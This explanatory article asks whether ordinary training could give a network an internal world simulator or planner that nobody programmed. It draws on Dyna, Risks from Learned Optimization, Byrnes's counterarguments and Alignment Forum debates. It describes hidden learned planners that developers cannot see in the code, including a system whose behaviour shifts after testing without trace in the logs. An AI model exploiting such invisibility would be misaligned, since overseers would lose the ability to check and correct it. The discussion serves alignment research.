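# Can an AI system come to learn from an internal simulator of the world by accident?

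## What the question means: having a world model, planning with it and learning from it

Some AI systems practise inside a simulator of their world. A game program tries out a line of moves on an internal board before making a move, and a robot rehearses a movement in a learned model of its own arm. In the well-known systems, people built the simulator or wrote the code that learns it. It is harder to say whether ordinary training can produce the same arrangement without anyone intending or programming it. A neural network would have to hold a model of its world, run that model forward and change its behaviour because of the results.

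The answer matters because developers know what their code contains but know far less about what a trained network computes. A developer who finds no planner in the code may conclude that the trained system does not plan. A commenter on *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), imagined a company where this happens. Its staff believe a system would need planning to do serious harm, and they stop worrying because they see none in the source code, but the system has learned to plan during training. The commenter guessed that such a company would probably be right not to worry, since systems without a human-written place for planning might stay too weak to be dangerous. Another participant leaned the other way, and both called their views hunches. The dispute goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization*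 (2019), which separates the outer algorithm, the training procedure that people wrote, from any inner algorithm that the trained network carries out.

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), points out that researchers can look at the futures a simulator generates when it is a separate component. They would not be able to do this with a simulator that formed inside a general-purpose network. If the network also learned from its imagined runs, its behaviour could change after its developers had finished testing it, and the logs would contain no new real experience to explain the change.

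### Reinforcement learning, with and without a model

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system's actions earn reward and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more. The system, usually called an agent, observes its situation and acts, then receives a number as reward and enters a new situation. Its policy maps situations to actions. Its value function estimates the future reward from each situation, which is useful because reward often comes late. A strong opening move in chess, for example, earns nothing at the time. Programmers usually discount delayed reward, so that a reward one step later counts for, say, nine tenths as much. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy and the values, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections.

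Researchers sort the algorithms into two families. A model-based algorithm contains an explicit world model, a component that takes a situation and an action and predicts what comes next. AlphaZero, which searches future moves using the rules of the game, and MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules, are both model-based. A model-free algorithm has no such component and adjusts the policy or the values directly from what happened. Zidan and colleagues describe modern algorithms as a continuum, with many hybrids between the two families.

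The labels "model-based" and "model-free" describe an algorithm's code. A model-free algorithm can train a very large network, and that network could compute predictions along the way if they help it earn reward. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### Three properties that often get run together

A system has a world model if it holds information that can be used to predict how the world will change, including in response to actions. It plans if it chooses actions by generating possible sequences of actions and judging their predicted consequences. It learns from simulated experience if imagined outcomes change its later behaviour. The world model is an internal simulator when the system itself runs it forward, step by step, to produce that experience.

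A robot vacuum cleaner could have a world model without planning with it or learning from it. Suppose the robot keeps a floor plan marked with its own position and predicts where each motor command will take it. This gives it a world model that includes the effects of its actions. But it never uses the predictions to compare routes, only to detect when a wheel slips, and it backs off if its predicted and observed positions disagree.

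The robot is planning if it works out several routes before it sets off, predicts how much dirt and battery charge each one involves, and takes the best. If it then erases the calculation, it has to repeat the whole computation when it starts from the same corner the next day. Many chess programs have worked like this, searching through thousands of positions for a move and then discarding the results.

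Learning has to leave a trace, either in the network's weights or in whatever the system holds in memory during a run. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes a growing role for learning at inference time, when people query a finished model, alongside the older emphasis on learning during training. Memory is especially relevant to an accidental simulator because once developers have frozen a network's weights, anything it learns has to be stored in its internal activity or in text and notes that it carries along. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* describes agents that come to run a second reinforcement learning algorithm in their activations, which lets them adapt to a new task while the weights stay fixed. These agents adapt to real rewards, however, and learning from imagined ones takes a further step.

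An agent that works out a ten-move plan, remembers it and carries it out is a borderline case of learning from a world model. Strictly, imagined outcomes have changed its later behaviour, but it has retained only the plan. The vacuum cleaner would be a much clearer case if it imagined getting stuck under a sofa and afterwards avoided low furniture in every room.

Learning from a world model requires having one, but it doesn't require using the model to plan each action. An agent can train on simulated experience between actions and then act without looking ahead. Reinforcement learning researchers use "planning" for both looking ahead and learning from simulated experience, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a research summary on a game-playing agent, distinguishes decision-time planning, which selects the next action by predicting consequences,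 from background planning, which improves the policy or the values through interaction with a world model during training. Background planning is the same thing as learning from simulated experience. So showing that a network looks ahead before it acts does not by itself show that it learns from what it predicts.

Researchers also disagree over whether planning should be defined by mechanism or by behaviour. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) asks whether a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be said not to plan merely because it contains no explicit look-ahead. The paper measures planning by behaviour: whether the agent copes with new arrangements of a puzzle, learns from fairly little data, and does better when given extra time to compute. This is reasonable for someone worried about what a system will do, since foresight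 has consequences however the network produces it. But these tests cannot establish whether the network contains a simulator. A large enough collection of good rules of thumb might behave like a planner on any given set of puzzles, and only an examination of the network's internal activity could distinguish the two.

### When a representation counts as a world model

Claims that a network "has a world model" mean little until someone says what would count against them. A usable test comes from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Their example is also a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the real living room. A camera, the observation function α, turns the state of the room into an input X, and the network turns X into motor commands Y. Cut the network at some intermediate layer and call the activity there Z, so that a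 first part f₁ leads from X to Z and a second part f₂ from Z to Y. Finally, let M be a simplified picture of the world, here the robot's place on a floor plan, and let φ be the function that maps the real room to that picture. The layer contains the world model M if there is a simple function g for which

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world. In words, a simple reading of the network's activity gives the same answer as looking at the room and marking the floor plan oneself.

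The restriction to simple functions matters because, without it, g could be elaborate enough to work out the floor plan by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network. Researchers commonly allow only linear functions. A small classifier trained to do this kind of reading is called a probe.

Li and colleagues then add conditions to screen out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read M straight from the input. If the robot's coordinates were printed in a corner of the camera image, for example, finding them in a deep layer would not show that the network had learned them. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can read M from the output. This rules out a network whose task is to report its position, because the task itself requires the network to represent that position. A world model is "causal" if M predicts some aspect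 of what the network does. Researchers usually test this by intervening on the internal activity and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

They illustrate the causal condition with a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. This shows that the network uses the neuron, although the neuron is only a partial model of the writer's state of mind because it does not determine each next character.

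High accuracy is not enough to satisfy the definition. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network that passes the test may still combine a genuine world model with brittle rules of thumb, and in practice the equation above will hold only approximately.

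This test sets a minimum requirement for a simulator. It checks whether the network represents the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. Zidan and colleagues also require a world model to predict what follows from particular actions, run forward over many steps and serve some decision. The sentiment neuron passes the 2025 test but meets neither of the first two of these requirements. Li and colleagues note that some networks built to generate the next frame of a game are called "world models" but do not necessarily contain a world model in their sense. A probe that finds the state of a game board inside a network is therefore evidence that the network has the raw material for a world model, but evidence of a simulator has to show the network computing later states from that one.

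### Dyna, and a corridor of five squares

The classic design for learning from simulated experience is Richard Sutton's, from the 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. In its simplest form the program repeats a short loop:

1. Take an action in the real world and observe the reward and the next situation.
2. Update the value of the situation just left.
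3. Record in the model what the action led to.
4. Several times over, pick a remembered situation and action, look up the outcome in the model, and apply the same update as in step 2, as if it had just happened.

Dyna learns from simulated experience with the same rule it uses for real experience. It still acts quickly because it does not look ahead when choosing an action; in Sutton's words, "no planning intervenes between perception and action".

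A small example shows what step 4 buys. Five squares, A to E, lie in a row. An agent starts at A and walks right until it enters E, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk; no other step earns anything. All values start at zero. After each step from a square s to the next square s′, with reward r, the agent applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where γ is the discount, here 0.9, and α is the learning rate, here 1. With a learning rate of 1 the old estimate drops out and the rule becomes V(s) ← r + 0.9 × V(s′).

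On the first walk, the agent steps from A to B and sets A's value to 0.9 times B's, which is still zero. The same happens at B and C. Only the last step changes a value, setting D to 1. On the second walk, the agent sets C to 0.9 because D is now worth 1. Each further walk carries the information back one more square.

| Experience so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
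| Two walks | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three walks | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Four walks | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One walk, then imagined updates of C, B and A | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row shows an agent that stored its first walk. Its model records that A leads to B, B to C and C to D, each for no reward, and that D leads to E for a reward of 1. Without moving, the agent imagines the step from C and sets C's value to 0.9, then does the same for B, giving 0.81, and A, giving 0.729. It ends with the same values as the agent without a model, after four real steps instead of sixteen.

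The order of the imagined updates matters. If the agent had updated A, B and C in that order, the updates of A and B would have changed nothing on the first pass, and it would have needed seven imagined updates instead of three. The model can also be wrong. If somebody removes the reward from E after the first walk, the stored model still contains it, and the imagined updates will give A a value of 0.729 even though the reward is gone. Sutton designed Dyna to work with models that are often incorrect, but longer imagined runs are riskier because small errors add up.

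The corridor table, with its four remembered steps, is a borderline case of a simulator. Replay is the widely used technique of training again on stored experience. *Organizing Experience* treats it as a model-based method in which the data themselves serve as the model. Replay avoids the errors of a learned model, but it does not roll out hypothetical trajectories over several steps. An agent can chain the corridor table's entries together to simulate a walk from A to E, but it cannot use them to predict the result of a step it never took. A learned model that generalises can predict such results, though its predictions may be wrong.

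Programmers wrote every part of Dyna: the table, the loop that revisits it and the rule that updates the values. A network that did the same by accident would need a counterpart for each part in its own activity. It would have to keep information about what leads to what, start imagined steps without being prompted by a current observation, and store the results where they guide later actions. Finding one of these parts in a trained network does not show that the others are there.

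### What "accidental" can mean

A simulator may be accidental in the sense that programmers didn't write it. They wrote no planner either, and training produced whatever the network contains. Anyone with access to the program can check whether its code includes a simulator or planner.

A planner may also be accidental in the sense that the developers do not know about it. It stops being accidental in this sense when someone finds it, even though the network has not changed. Conversely, a planner that one group built deliberately can be accidental in this sense for another team that reuses the software without noticing that it contains a planner.

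The simulator may also be a side effect of a choice made for another reason. A team might give an agent memory to help it cope with a camera that shows only part of the room, and the agent might then also use that memory to rehearse actions. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* describes the brain's predictive models as this kind of side effect, a by-product of evolution selecting for survival. In the paper's own experiment, however, the researchers wanted the agent to learn a model, so they limited what it could observe at each step to push it into learning one that filled the gaps. The model was accidental in the sense that the training objective did not include prediction.

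The agent that Guez and colleagues trained is a similar mixture. They didn't write a planner, but they chose a network with enough capacity to learn one and hoped it would. At the time, nobody knew whether the agent's apparent foresight came from internal planning or from elaborate rules of thumb. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later provided evidence from inside the network.

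A developer who relies on the source code to tell whether a system plans will be wrong if the system has an unknown planner that isn't written in the code. The best evidence of how often this will happen comes from cases where a world model or planner arose as a side effect, because developers who train for performance have no reason to create gaps in what an agent sees or to choose a network in the hope that it will plan. Experiments in which researchers did these things show that training can produce a world model or a planner, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will.

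### From a supplied simulator to a generic network

A simulator can also be designed to different degrees. At most, programmers supply the simulator itself, as when they gave AlphaZero the rules of chess. With less design, they supply a dedicated module and an objective, and the module learns the simulator from data, as in MuZero or Dyna.

Systems further along have no separate simulator. Programmers give the network the structure of a planning algorithm, and training fills in the content. Guez and colleagues list networks structured as search trees, as forward simulations, and as dynamic programming, a method that computes values by passing them back from each situation to the situations that lead to it, much as the corridor agent does. The network at the far end is built from standard parts and has no structure meant for planning.

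Whether a network counts as shaped or generic depends on its designers' purpose. The research summary *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* defines an explicit world model as anything that people introduce in order to approximate the dynamics of an environment, including networks shaped like planners as well as simulators. By that definition, the agent of Guez and colleagues has no explicit world model. But its memory is laid out as a grid, like the puzzle boards it was trained on, and it can run several rounds of internal computation for every move. The summary acknowledges that this design makes the agent especially well suited to learning to plan in a grid-based puzzle.

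A participant in the Alignment Forum exchange described this middle ground, in which developers strongly bias an agent toward learning a planning algorithm without forcing it to, and it learns one. Many experiments on unprogrammed planning fall somewhere in this middle ground. How much they show about ordinary training depends on how closely the network resembled the problem before training.

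## Arguments about whether training would invent planning unaided

The first detailed arguments about unprogrammed planning came when researchers had few ways to check for it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when ordinary training would produce a network that runs its own search. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing good results isn't enough to make something an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the optimizing and the cap does no searching.

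The definition of an optimizer covers both planning and learning, since a planner searches through plans and a learning algorithm searches through settings of a network's weights. An argument that training favours optimizers could therefore be a good reason to expect one but not the other. Hubinger and colleagues mostly give reasons to expect planning, while Steven Byrnes, who disagrees with them about how advanced AI will come about, mostly gives reasons to doubt that training will invent a powerful learner.

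### Why search might beat stored responses

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that search becomes more useful as a task becomes more varied. Without search, training has to find rules of thumb that work in every situation the network may face. A network that can search only has to find a good action for its current situation, and it can do this even if nothing similar came up in training. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules give perfect play, but chess and Go have far too many positions for that.

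They make the argument more precise with a toy model. It measures the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Suppose a task contains N different situations, each needing a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. The trained network may supply a further x bits in each situation by searching for itself, but training has to spend f(x) bits on building a network that can do so. Training spreads whatever it has left over the N situations, so each situation receives

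x + (P − f(x)) / N

bits. Only the second term shrinks as N grows.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that training supplies a million bits, and that a search procedure takes 600,000 bits to build and contributes 40 bits in each situation.

| Different situations | Bits per situation without inner search | Bits per situation with inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,040 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 67 |
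| 100,000 | 10 | 44 |

Preparing a response to each situation works much better than search when there are a hundred situations, and much worse when there are a hundred thousand. The two work equally well when the number of situations, N, equals f(x)/x, which is 15,000 here. Once there is enough training to produce the search procedure at all, more training doesn't change this threshold, so in this model variety matters more than the amount of training.

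The model assumes a lot, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. It treats situations as separate, but real situations overlap. A rule of thumb about protecting the king helps in millions of chess positions, so chess needs far fewer separate policies than it has positions. The model also assumes that training will find the best balance between prepared responses and search. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps and may never find that balance.

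Their other main argument, about compression, is that training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a general procedure can be much shorter than the list of responses it produces. Suppose a network has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. The full list of turns is long, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours the shortest program that works, it might produce a procedure that solves all mazes even though the network was trained on only one.

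A short procedure need not involve planning, though. Following the left-hand wall leads out of many mazes, with detours into dead ends, and requires no map or comparison of routes. Compression is a reason to expect general rules, but it is a reason to expect search only where no such simple rule does well enough. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is less clear how strongly realistic training methods select for search than it is for an imaginary method that always finds the shortest program.

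They add that a system trained around people may have another route to planning. Because people plan, predicting their actions may require some machinery for reasoning about plans, which the system could then reuse to choose its own actions. This could matter for any network trained on data people produce, even if nobody asks it to model them.

### From a built-in tree search to a learned one

Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN, a planner that people designed, to illustrate what an accidental planner might look like. A Q-network takes in a situation and estimates the future reward from each available action. TreeQN is a variant that makes these estimates by searching a tree of possible futures in its own learned representation of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues write that "one could imagine" an ordinary deep Q-network, or DQN, learning a similar algorithm if the network were expressive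 enough.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar remark about Universal Planning Networks, which are programmed to improve a plan step by step using gradient descent. Experiments had shown that recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, can learn optimization procedures. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that training could possibly produce the whole design, again assuming a very expressive network.

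In both remarks, they claim only that such a planner is possible. They make a stronger claim about chess, that if a straightforward DQN could play it well with a reasonable amount of computation, it would plausibly have to carry out something like a tree search internally. They pointed out that the best chess and Go programs at the time used search procedures written by people. This was fair evidence that search helps in these games, but weaker evidence that a network could not play well without it, because a network might replace a great deal of search with good judgement of positions.

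### What could keep training from finding a planner

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why a planner might fail to appear even where it would help. Gradient descent can only reach a planner through a series of small changes that mostly improve performance. Search procedures are complicated, and a large part of one may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. For example, a network that predicts the results of its moves but cannot compare those results cannot use its predictions to plan.

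This obstacle is smaller if each part is useful on its own. The robot vacuum cleaner that predicted its own position to detect wheel slip had a use for a world model before it did any planning. Training could produce a world model for a purpose like that and later build a planner on top of it.

Training that penalises slow networks will tend to favour responses worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the fewest layers would ever be an optimizer. Every step of a computation in a circuit needs its own hardware, so a circuit can't carry out a long search by repeating a short loop. A network that passes information straight from input to output has much the same problem.

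Memory makes search easier because it lets a network save intermediate results and continue a computation later. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected recurrent networks to be more likely to search than networks without memory. Memory that lasts from one episode to the next would also allow longer-term learning. They described such memory in 2019 as completely hypothetical, but language-model agents that keep notes between sessions now have a rough version of it.

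Two of their other points weigh against planning in many ordinary systems. Developers in 2019 typically used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours doing the work in training. That balance has shifted as language models use more computation on each answer. If programmers have already supplied a search, as in AlphaZero, the network has less need to develop its own.

### The view that Byrnes rejects

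Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objected to a particular forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. The forecast compares training to evolution, which produced the human brain without understanding it. Byrnes defines it by three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
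2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so people don't know how the inner algorithm operates.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and it can answer hard questions without the outer algorithm running.

Byrnes's example of the second condition is very close to an accidental simulator. The inner algorithm might contain a reinforcement learning component that does tree search, without the programmers knowing that either is there or why the algorithm learns. He considers this unlikely as a route to AGI. He readily accepts a future in which any two of the conditions hold, such as one where people design a learning algorithm and automated search adjusts its settings.

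His conclusion about AGI is therefore compatible with networks learning to plan. A modest planner inside a game-playing network would not refute it, and small accidental planners could be common even if he is right. Some of his arguments apply to those smaller planners much more than others do.

### Are learning algorithms better left to people?

Byrnes first argued from precedent. He wrote that engineers who wanted flapping-wing aircraft studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines by automated selection, and that people had likewise invented every well-known learning algorithm directly. A commenter replied that machine learning differs from other engineering because it already depends on enormous automated searches, and that trained networks had improved greatly with little change to the algorithms that train them. Byrnes granted that such comparisons "only go so far".

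He explains this pattern by arguing that automated design works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture a great many details about the shapes and colours of things. Learning algorithms are the opposite, because they rest on a few general principles and can take weeks to run on a large cluster of computers.

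Several commenters responded by citing GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 can handle a new case of the same kind without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A commenter whom Byrnes addresses as Rohin counted this as a learning algorithm that training had discovered, since no one wrote the procedure GPT-3 uses. Another pointed out that GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it.

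Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 does some learning of this sort but doubted it could go far enough. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles builds up thousands of connected pieces of knowledge, from the feel of a chain clicking into place to the look of a loose one. He thought a network could build such a structure in its weights, but not in its temporary activity. Rohin suggested a system could learn linear algebra without changing any weights by keeping its new knowledge in an external memory or a very large internal one.

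Rohin suggested that his main disagreement with Byrnes was over whether a reasonably efficient AGI could do without editing its own weights after training. Byrnes agreed that this was a crux, though he would have said "effective" rather than "efficient". Much stronger language models have since solved far harder problems with their weights fixed, so Byrnes's doubts about GPT-3 are a poor guide to what such models can't do now. The example already weakens the precedent against an accidental simulator, because ordinary training on text produced a way of learning that nobody had programmed. However, the models are learning from text they actually receive, which gives no direct evidence of learning from imagined events.

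### How much design a slow search can do

Byrnes also argues that an outer search would get far too little information to invent a new kind of learning if each candidate inner algorithm had to build up a common-sense understanding of the world from nothing, as a human brain does. Byrnes expects one trial to last at least weeks or months. The outer algorithm would therefore get so few results that it could supply only dozens of bits of design, which is enough to adjust some settings.

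One commenter objected that automated search had already invented a learning rule. In 2021 work by Co-Reyes and colleagues, an evolutionary search over possible rules arrived at temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes the corridor agent's value update. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. He calculated that this formula contained at most 104 bits of information, which corresponds to at most 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, or about 2 × 10³¹.

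That is a large number of formulas but a tiny part of the space of all algorithms. Byrnes estimated that to run the winning method, he would have to write probably thousands of lines of ordinary code, including the code that stores experience and selects actions. The researchers also deliberately chose a search space that could express existing algorithms, so it included temporal-difference learning. They could read the winning formula and explain why it worked, so it was very different from a planner that nobody knows about.

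Byrnes also wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, attempts to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had not led to state-of-the-art results. Learned algorithms have done better since. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) cites earlier cases in which learned reinforcement learning algorithms outperformed hand-crafted ones, and its own learned update rule equals or beats the traditional optimizers when trained on one environment or a small set of them. But the rule's designers based its inputs and the structure of its output on solutions people had already proposed. The result weakens Byrnes's point about performance but leaves his point about who does the design largely intact.

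The counting argument is much weaker against accidental planning, because it depends on each trial being long, and a game-playing network can go through millions of short games. Byrnes himself contrasts his slow search with the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, which drew on many gigabytes of information. The argument is also weak against small inner learners, because a network that only has to adapt within a few hundred steps can be given many trials, even if that isn't possible for one that has to learn about the whole world.

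### Solving the same problem twice

A system might instead start with a great deal of knowledge from training and then extend it without help. Byrnes finds this version of the forecast the hardest to rule out, but he has two objections. First, training would need to solve the problem of building up knowledge twice, once with the outer algorithm, which stores information in weights, and again with an inner algorithm, which works on different principles and stores information in the network's activity. Second, he thinks programmers would find it easier to keep the outer algorithm running while people use the system.

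The other difficulty is incentives. Suppose training rewards a network for reading a biology textbook and answering questions about it. The network can do well by learning from the book as it reads, or by already knowing biology. The more it already knows, the less it gains from learning. Byrnes argues that evolution faced no such conflict because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to hold most of what an adult knows. Hubinger and colleagues had made the related point that training sets a network's weights directly, so it lacks the bottleneck that forces evolution to compress the design of a brain.

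Training can remove the conflict by changing the facts from one run to the next. If the textbook described a different invented animal each time, no amount of stored biology would answer the questions, and the network would have to learn by reading. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* builds its argument on this kind of variation. It lists four conditions under which a network can learn to run a second reinforcement learning algorithm internally:

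- The agent's observations carry information about reward.
- They also carry information about its past actions.
- It has a memory that lasts through time.
- It trains on a range of tasks.

The first three conditions let an agent work out which of its actions brought it closer to reward and keep that information for later. The range of tasks makes this useful, because in a single unchanging task the agent could learn a fixed sequence of actions instead. The post argues that most reinforcement learning meets all four conditions by default. An agent with no internal memory can still use its surroundings as memory, though this is harder to learn.

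The post interprets the last condition rather loosely, counting one maze with a random starting square as a range of tasks. It describes this as somewhat pedantic. An agent in that maze could store the layout in its weights and then have very little to learn during a run. It would have a strong reason to learn only if something it had to discover, such as the location of the exit, changed between runs. The conditions are common, but how much learning they encourage varies widely.

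Some commenters shared Byrnes's doubt about building the same ability twice. One thought it would be strange for a system to learn English in its weights and later learn French by completely different means. The same person expected advanced systems to edit their weights after training, perhaps with an update method that training had produced. Rohin thought it plausible that a system would keep general reasoning in its weights and most facts in memory. These views give little reason to doubt that planning could arise by accident, because a planner can use knowledge that training has already put in the weights and doesn't need a second way to acquire it.

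### Could a plain LSTM learn tree search?

Byrnes's argument about efficiency applies directly to planning. A computer runs every network of a given architecture with nearly the same low-level operations, whatever the network has learned. If an inner algorithm needs a different operation, such as sorting a list or looking up an item in memory, the network has to imitate it with the available ones, which are mostly matrix multiplications. As an extreme comparison, Byrnes imagines running two ordinary programs on a simulated Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer. Both would still work, but probably many orders of magnitude more slowly than normal.

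A commenter expected a much smaller penalty, guessing that a single well-chosen network architecture could run nearly any algorithm people care about with far less than tenfold overhead. Designers can choose an architecture that suits the fastest hardware, and training can then make good use of the operations it offers. For any two algorithms, the overhead is at most twofold, since designers could build a circuit for each and leave one idle.

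In reply, Byrnes asked whether training could get a plain LSTM to "start internally doing something equivalent to tree search", and "If so, how inefficient will it be?" An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a standard recurrent design that updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Byrnes assumed it would be slower by orders of magnitude. Tree search has to query a model repeatedly, keep track of its place, play out part of an imaginary game, then go back and update its estimates. He thought a plain LSTM had the wrong kind of operations for this, except in the extreme case where it emulated a Turing machine running the search.

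The two overhead estimates imply very different planning abilities. If every position offers three moves, looking one move further ahead takes about three times as much computation. A tenfold overhead would therefore shorten a network's search by about two moves, and a thousandfold overhead by about six. A network might still plan usefully after losing two moves, but one that can only run a shallow search would probably have no search left after losing six.

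Neither side measured anything, and they were partly answering different questions. The commenter assumed that designers would choose an architecture to make general computation efficient, while Byrnes asked about one chosen without tree search in mind. He suggested testing how poorly a plain LSTM would perform. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* presents evidence of internal planning in a recurrent network, but that network has a grid-shaped memory suited to its puzzle, so the result addresses a somewhat easier version of the challenge.

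Byrnes anticipated the reply that nobody would build an advanced system from plain LSTMs. He agreed, and took this as support for his view that progress comes from people inventing better learning algorithms. But people can improve an architecture for general reasons and make planning easier without meaning to. A larger memory or more computation per step might be enough for training to produce a planner, which would still be accidental.

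Efficiency also matters less for whether a planner arises by accident than for which of two engineering projects succeeds. Byrnes argues that if one team designs its learning algorithm by hand and a rival relies on a giant automated search, the first team's system will run faster. But gradient descent changes a network in whatever direction improves its performance, even if a programmer could have written a planner a thousand times as fast. An inefficient planner can therefore persist through training as long as it helps more than the rules of thumb the same network could have used.

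### The 2023 exchange and Byrnes's later view

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* brought the dispute back to planning. It argues separately for learned planning and learned learning, and calls the evidence for planning weak. That evidence includes the behaviour of the agent that Guez and colleagues trained, and the fact that the human prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, appears to run a learned reinforcement learning algorithm too. The post relies mostly on a theoretical argument about what an agent should do when it is unsure which task it faces.

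If h is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and ψ stands for the hidden facts of the task, training pushes the agent's policy towards

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ

where P(a | h) is the probability that action a is the best one. The formula takes each possible version of the task, asks which action would be best in it, and weights the answer by how likely that version is. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the exit is on the left and a 30 per cent chance that it is on the right. Going left then has a 70 per cent chance of being best. The post suggests that a network could approximate this by considering a few likely versions of the task in turn, perhaps predicting the consequences of different actions in each, which would resemble planning.

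As the post notes, a network could also learn rules of thumb that approximate the whole formula at once. In the example, it might go straight from the clues to a preference for the left. The formula also includes uncertain facts about the present, which a network can weigh without simulating a series of future steps. The network would simulate only if predicting consequences were the most efficient way to tell which action is best.

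Byrnes, the commenter who imagined a company reassured by its source code, expected dangerous systems to have a human-written planner. He thought such a system might also produce a dangerous planner by mistake, much as people might. He acknowledged that model-free training could in principle produce dangerous abilities, since evolution had produced humans.

The reply in that exchange appealed to the "Bitter Lesson", the idea that general methods that learn from data tend to beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge. On this view, a planner that training discovers might be much better than one that programmers write. Byrnes, citing his efficiency argument, said he expected the discovered planner to be much worse. He had earlier argued that the Bitter Lesson favours writing learning algorithms and gives no reason to stop writing them. The middle position, in which designers strongly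 favour planning without requiring it, avoids much of the disagreement because people supply suitable operations and training determines how to use them.

Byrnes still held a similar view of learning in March 2026. In a discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he wrote that if any of the proposals for language models that keep learning after training worked, the continual learning would come from ordinary code that gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop, rather than from a model that had learned to imitate people who learn. His argument is about imitation. Rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks it can only do by learning along the way would put much more direct pressure on it to develop that ability.

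### When it would pay to remember an imagined result

The arguments for planning do not easily extend to learning from simulated experience. Search helps most in new situations, but storing its conclusions is of little use if those situations never recur. The arguments that a network could learn how to learn apply equally well to one that never simulates anything.

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to a direct argument when they remark that memory lets a network save intermediate results. For example, a delivery robot that works in a different building each day can't have the best routes stored in its weights, but it will pass through the same junctions many times in a day. If working out a route takes a hundred internal steps and the robot needs it fifty times, planning afresh each time takes five thousand steps, while remembering the answer takes a hundred plus a little for each recall.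 If the robot also has to act quickly, it would benefit from working out routes while it waits for a lift and keeping the results.

Even this robot might remember only a map of where it has been and use quick rules to read routes from it. People, however, do learn from imagined events. Byrnes describes how they can learn something new just by thinking about a problem, because they can run experiments in their heads. He expects AI systems to gain more of this ability too, but from algorithms that people develop.

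He also extended his LSTM challenge to replay. He wrote that a plain LSTM could replay games in principle, but that it has the wrong kind of computation for storing many games and returning to them at the right moment. A network that learned from imagined games would face the same difficulty and would also have to generate the games. The argument from reachability is therefore stronger against accidental learning from a simulator than against accidental planning, because the network needs more parts in place before it gains anything from combining them.

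## Theorems: must a capable agent contain a world model?

The arguments so far were about what training is likely to produce. A few theorems avoid that uncertainty by assuming a finished agent that performs well, however it was trained, and deriving what information it must contain.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result of this sort comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that keeps an outcome steady while the system around it varies, as a control tower does with air traffic. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is predictable. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state of the system.

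To prove the theorem, suppose that a regulator in the same state sometimes acts to produce one outcome and sometimes another. It could make the outcome more predictable by favouring whichever of the two is already more common, so it isn't one of the best regulators. If its actions all lead to the same outcome, varying them gains nothing, and the simplest regulator uses only one.

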